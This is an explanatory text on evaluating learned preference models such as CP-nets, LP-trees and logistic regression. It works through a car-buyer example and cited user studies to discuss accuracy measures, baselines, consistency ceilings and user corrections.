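A CP-net can leave a pair undecided, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how the tester counted such pairs. The table shows results for three models on all 28 pairs of cars, tested against the buyer who gives 2.5 points to a low price, 2 to electric fuel and 1 to a gearbox that suits the fuel. All three models have the buyer's four rules right, and the two trees differ only in their order of importance.

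| Model | Correct | Wrong | Undecided | Correct, of all pairs | Correct, of decided pairs | Correct if a coin settles the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-net | 22 | 0 | 6 | 79% | 100% | 89% |
| Tree: price, fuel, gearbox | 27 | 1 | 0 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Tree: fuel, gearbox, price | 23 | 5 | 0 | 82% | 82% | 82% |

The CP-net ranks last, first or second, depending on the column. The last column is the right measure for a shop that has to order every pair, while the number of wrong pairs matters most for a program that can stop and ask. Publishing all three counts is best because readers can calculate the percentages from them.

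Simulations raise a further problem, because the true preferences may leave some pairs unordered. *Learning Conditional Preference Networks from Optimal Choices* (Siler, 2017) uses two measures. The first is the share of the true comparisons that the learned model also contains. The second is the number of comparisons that the true and learned models share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If the true preferences were the CP-net in the table, with its 22 comparisons, the price-first tree would score 22/22 = 100% on the first measure and 22/28 = 79% on the second. The second score is lower because the tree orders six pairs that the CP-net leaves unordered.

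### Comparison with a simple numerical model

An accuracy of 85% is less impressive if a simpler model gets 88%. The obvious choice for the simpler model is an additive one, which adds up a score for each attribute value, like the car buyer's points. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, can fit these scores to a set of comparisons. For a fair test, both models need the same comparisons and the same information. If the tree can make the gearbox preference depend on the fuel, the additive model should have a score for each combination of gearbox and fuel.

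A tie between the models is hard to interpret, because an additive model can imitate any LP-tree with fixed preferences and a fixed order over binary attributes. For example, scores of 4, 2 and 1 exactly reproduce a strict order of importance over three attributes. Someone who never makes trade-offs will therefore fit both models. If the two tie, the tree has the advantage that a buyer can read it. A clear win for the additive model is more informative, because it suggests that the person makes trade-offs the tree can't express.

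Random models are also worth including, because in Siler's simulations CP-nets learned from only five choices generally reproduced the true preferences worse than randomly generated ones did.

### The option the model ranks first

Many programs use only the top of the ranking, so the last test measures how good the recommended option is. With all eight cars in stock, the three models in the table all recommend the buyer's favourite. When only the expensive electric automatic and the cheap petrol automatic are left, the buyer prefers the electric car by 3 points to 2.5. The price-first tree recommends the petrol car, which is its one mistake in 28 pairs. The other tree makes five mistakes but recommends the electric car here, and the CP-net recommends neither.

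A shop doesn't have real buyers' scores to check the model against, but it can put the recommended car among a few others in random order, without marking it, and count how often buyers pick it. It should do this with many different sets of cars, since each set tests only one decision.

### The ceiling set by the person's own consistency

If a buyer answers the same question differently on two occasions, a model that always predicts the same answer to that question can't match both. As a rule of thumb, a model can't be expected to match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them.

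The true ceiling on a model's accuracy can be somewhat higher than the rate at which a person's repeated answers agree. Suppose a buyer picks car A over car B 80% of the time. Two of the buyer's answers then agree only 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts A is right 80% of the time, because only the buyer's answers vary. The two rates are equal if the buyer is certain about half the questions and guesses on the other half. Two answers then agree 75% of the time, and the best possible model is also right 75% of the time.

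In general, if repeated answers agree at an average rate r, the ceiling lies between

r and (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2.

In Clayton and colleagues' surveys, people's repeated answers agreed 77% of the time, which limits a model's accuracy to a maximum somewhere between 77% and 87%. A model that scores 80% on such answers may have little left to learn, while one that scores 95% on a large test probably had some of the test answers in its training data. The tester can raise the maximum by asking each test question three times and using the majority answer. For a buyer who picks A 80% of the time, this raises it from 80% to about 90%, if the errors are independent.

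### Choosing the test pairs

Most of the 28 pairs of cars are easy, and every model in the table gets them right. On the six that involve a trade-off, the price-first tree gets five right and the tree that starts with fuel and gearbox gets one. The second tree's 82% accuracy on all pairs therefore comes mostly from the easy ones, and its accuracy on the six hard pairs is only 17%.

Hard pairs are also the ones buyers are likely to face, because only trade-offs remain once someone has filtered out the cars that are worse in every respect. Test pairs should therefore come from the lists customers see after filtering, rather than from random combinations of attribute values.

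A model trained on behaviour should also be tested on careful answers, because held-out clicks have the same biases as the clicks it learned from. The buyer in the earlier example wanted a cheap car but kept opening expensive listings. When price was at issue, this buyer chose the more expensive car in 60% of clicks but the cheaper one in 90% of answers. A model that ranks high prices above low ones would get 60% of the held-out clicks about price right, but only 10% of the answers. If the shop checked only the clicks, it would conclude that the model was better than guessing.

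The shop should keep these answers out of the training data. With 400 answers pooled from many customers, the margin of error at 80% accuracy is about four points.

### Do people decide as these models say?

A model can predict people's choices well without describing how they make them. Allen, Chen and colleagues (2015) argue in *Beyond theory and data in preference modeling* that predicting past choices is not enough to validate a preference model, and that researchers also need controlled experiments with people. They want psychologists and AI researchers to design these experiments together.

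They argue from three mistakes that researchers can make with existing data. Researchers may introduce bias when they clean the data. For example, someone who deletes all answers that form cycles will then find that people's preferences fit a ranking. Researchers may also mistake correlation for causality. If a factory fits sunroofs only to automatics, the sales data will seem to show that wanting a sunroof depends on the gearbox. Finally, researchers may test data in a different context from the one that produced them, for example by using class labels for tumours or mushrooms in place of people's choices.

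An experiment also lets researchers choose pairs on which the theories disagree. The 2.5-point buyer adds up points, but a tree that puts price first is wrong about only one of the 28 pairs. An experimenter can ask about that pair several times and in different versions, while records of everyday choices might never include it. A shop that only wants to predict next month's sales probably doesn't need this test. The test matters more if the program will explain the model to the buyer or use it for kinds of cars that nobody has yet been offered.

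*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2026) compares rule-based and additive models on Boerstler and colleagues' data, in which people chose which of two patients should get a kidney. Its model first applies a rule to each attribute, such as ignoring it or counting only whether it exceeds a threshold. It then adds up the results for each patient and turns the difference between the patients into a probability of choosing one over the other. The rule for one attribute may depend on the value of another.

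The researchers fitted a separate model to each person, using 70% of the answers for training and 30% for testing, and repeated this 20 times. They also simulated five decision-makers who used rules that people had described in interviews. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | 15 people | 40 people | Simulated decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
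| Drift-diffusion model, with response times | 89% | 88% | – |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model beat logistic regression by four points on the simulated decision-makers, but by no more than one point on real people. One reason may be that people answered the disputed pairs inconsistently. Their answers matched their usual answer less than 90% of the time, so there may be little room for improvement. Another possibility is that most people's rules are close enough to adding up weighted attributes for logistic regression to predict their choices well.

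The results don't settle whether people decide lexicographically. Cousins and colleagues did not test an LP-tree or a CP-net, and the decision tree in the table is an ordinary classifier. Their model is additive in its second stage. They derive this form from axioms, one of which requires every probability between 0 and 1 to occur for some pair. Someone who always picks the cheaper car violates that axiom.

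There is better evidence that some people's preferences are conditional. One participant considered the years of life a patient would gain only if the patient had no dependents, and treated one dependent as nearly equivalent to two. The two-stage model revealed both patterns and predicted this person's choices with 78% accuracy, compared with 76% for logistic regression, which revealed neither. That difference is well within the variation between repetitions, so the case for the two-stage model depends on its explanation being right, which nobody checked with the participant.

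In the interviews that the simulations were based on, some people said they counted how many attributes favoured each patient. Counting gives every attribute the same weight, which is close to the opposite of a lexicographic rule. The forest of three trees ranked cars in a similar way, by their number of good values. People also used different rules, so a model that fits a population on average may describe few of its members.

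### Can people describe their own preferences?

Boutilier and colleagues originally intended people to write their own CP-nets. Siler cites studies in which non-experts often struggled to produce a CP-net that matched the preferences they claimed to have, let alone their choices.

In the Greek master's thesis *Αναπαράσταση πραγματικών προτιμήσεων χρηστών σε δίκτυα προτιμήσεων υπό συνθήκη* (Ζήτης [Zitis], 2018), 12 people each drew a CP-net of their preferences about vehicles and then chose between pictures of vehicles. Across 1,967 valid pairs, the nets predicted the person's choice correctly for 441, incorrectly for 289, and made no prediction for 1,237. They were therefore right on 22% of all pairs and 60% of the pairs they decided. If the undecided pairs had been settled by coin toss, the overall figure would have been 54%. Ten of the 12 nets were right more often than wrong, so the drawings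 contained some information, but a shop that relied on them would have done little better than guessing.

Poor self-knowledge may not be the only reason the net mispredicted some choices. Some pictures repeatedly won or lost when the net predicted the opposite, and Zitis suggests that people found those vehicles attractive or ugly, which none of the attributes captured. He also considers whether people misunderstood the drawing tool, didn't pay attention, or had preferences that a CP-net can't express. With 12 participants, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

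### Letting the buyer correct the tree

People can more easily spot a mistake in a finished model than write a model from scratch. ILPref, an interactive program from 2019, relies on this. It asks binary queries, learns a preference tree from the answers and draws the tree for the user. A user who disagrees with the tree can reply with a correction such as "price matters more than seats". ILPref treats the correction as a hard constraint, so every later tree has to put price above seats. A greedy learner can obey this constraint by not placing seats until price is in the tree.

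Corrections help most where the comparisons provide little information. The car buyer's first eight comparisons couldn't show whether the preferred gearbox depended on the fuel or the price. A buyer who saw the wrong tree could point out the error without waiting for the program to find the right question. The buyer could also correct a tree that recommends manuals in cheap electric cars because it learned from a mistaken choice.

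A hard constraint is dangerous because no amount of evidence can overturn it. Suppose the car buyer likes to think of themselves as green and tells the program that fuel matters more than price. The best tree that satisfies this constraint gets comparisons 1 and 3 wrong, because in both the buyer chose a cheap petrol car over an expensive electric one. Even if the buyer then chooses cheap petrol cars a hundred times, the tree will still rank every electric car above every petrol car.

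Even an honest and accurate statement can mislead the program. The 2.5-point buyer can truthfully say that price matters more than fuel and more than the gearbox, which in everyday speech means that price has the most weight. But an LP-tree that puts price first ranks the cheap petrol automatic above the expensive electric one, and this buyer would choose the electric car. A statement may also depend on the range of values the person has in mind. Someone who says that price matters more than seats may be thinking of a £5,000 difference, and would happily pay £100 for two more seats.

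A safer program would restate the correction as a choice before accepting it, such as "So you would take the cheap petrol automatic over the expensive electric automatic?" It could also show the buyer any earlier answers that conflict with the correction. If the conflict remains, it can treat the statement as strong evidence rather than a constraint. Under the formula that weighted answers and clicks, a statement that is 95% reliable has a weight of 2.94, so two independent conflicting answers that are each 85% reliable would outweigh it, with a total of 3.47.

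Sometimes the program should accept the buyer's correction even though it makes the model's predictions worse. In an earlier version of their paper, Cousins and colleagues (2025) note that people use some rules only because they are tired or because of how a question was framed. They suggest finding such rules in the learned model and replacing them with rules that the person chooses. A buyer who keeps opening sports-car listings may want this kind of help. The program must therefore distinguish a correction to its description of the buyer's past choices from an instruction about how to choose from now on, because only a description can be wrong about past choices.

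ILPref had not yet been tested in a user study. Cousins and colleagues also leave it to future studies to test whether people understand and trust the models learned from their choices. A good study would fit two trees for each buyer, one with the buyer's corrections and one without, and compare how well they predict that buyer's choices a week later. Asking buyers whether they like the corrected tree would not be enough, because people may be pleased with a tree they have just edited even if it doesn't predict their choices.
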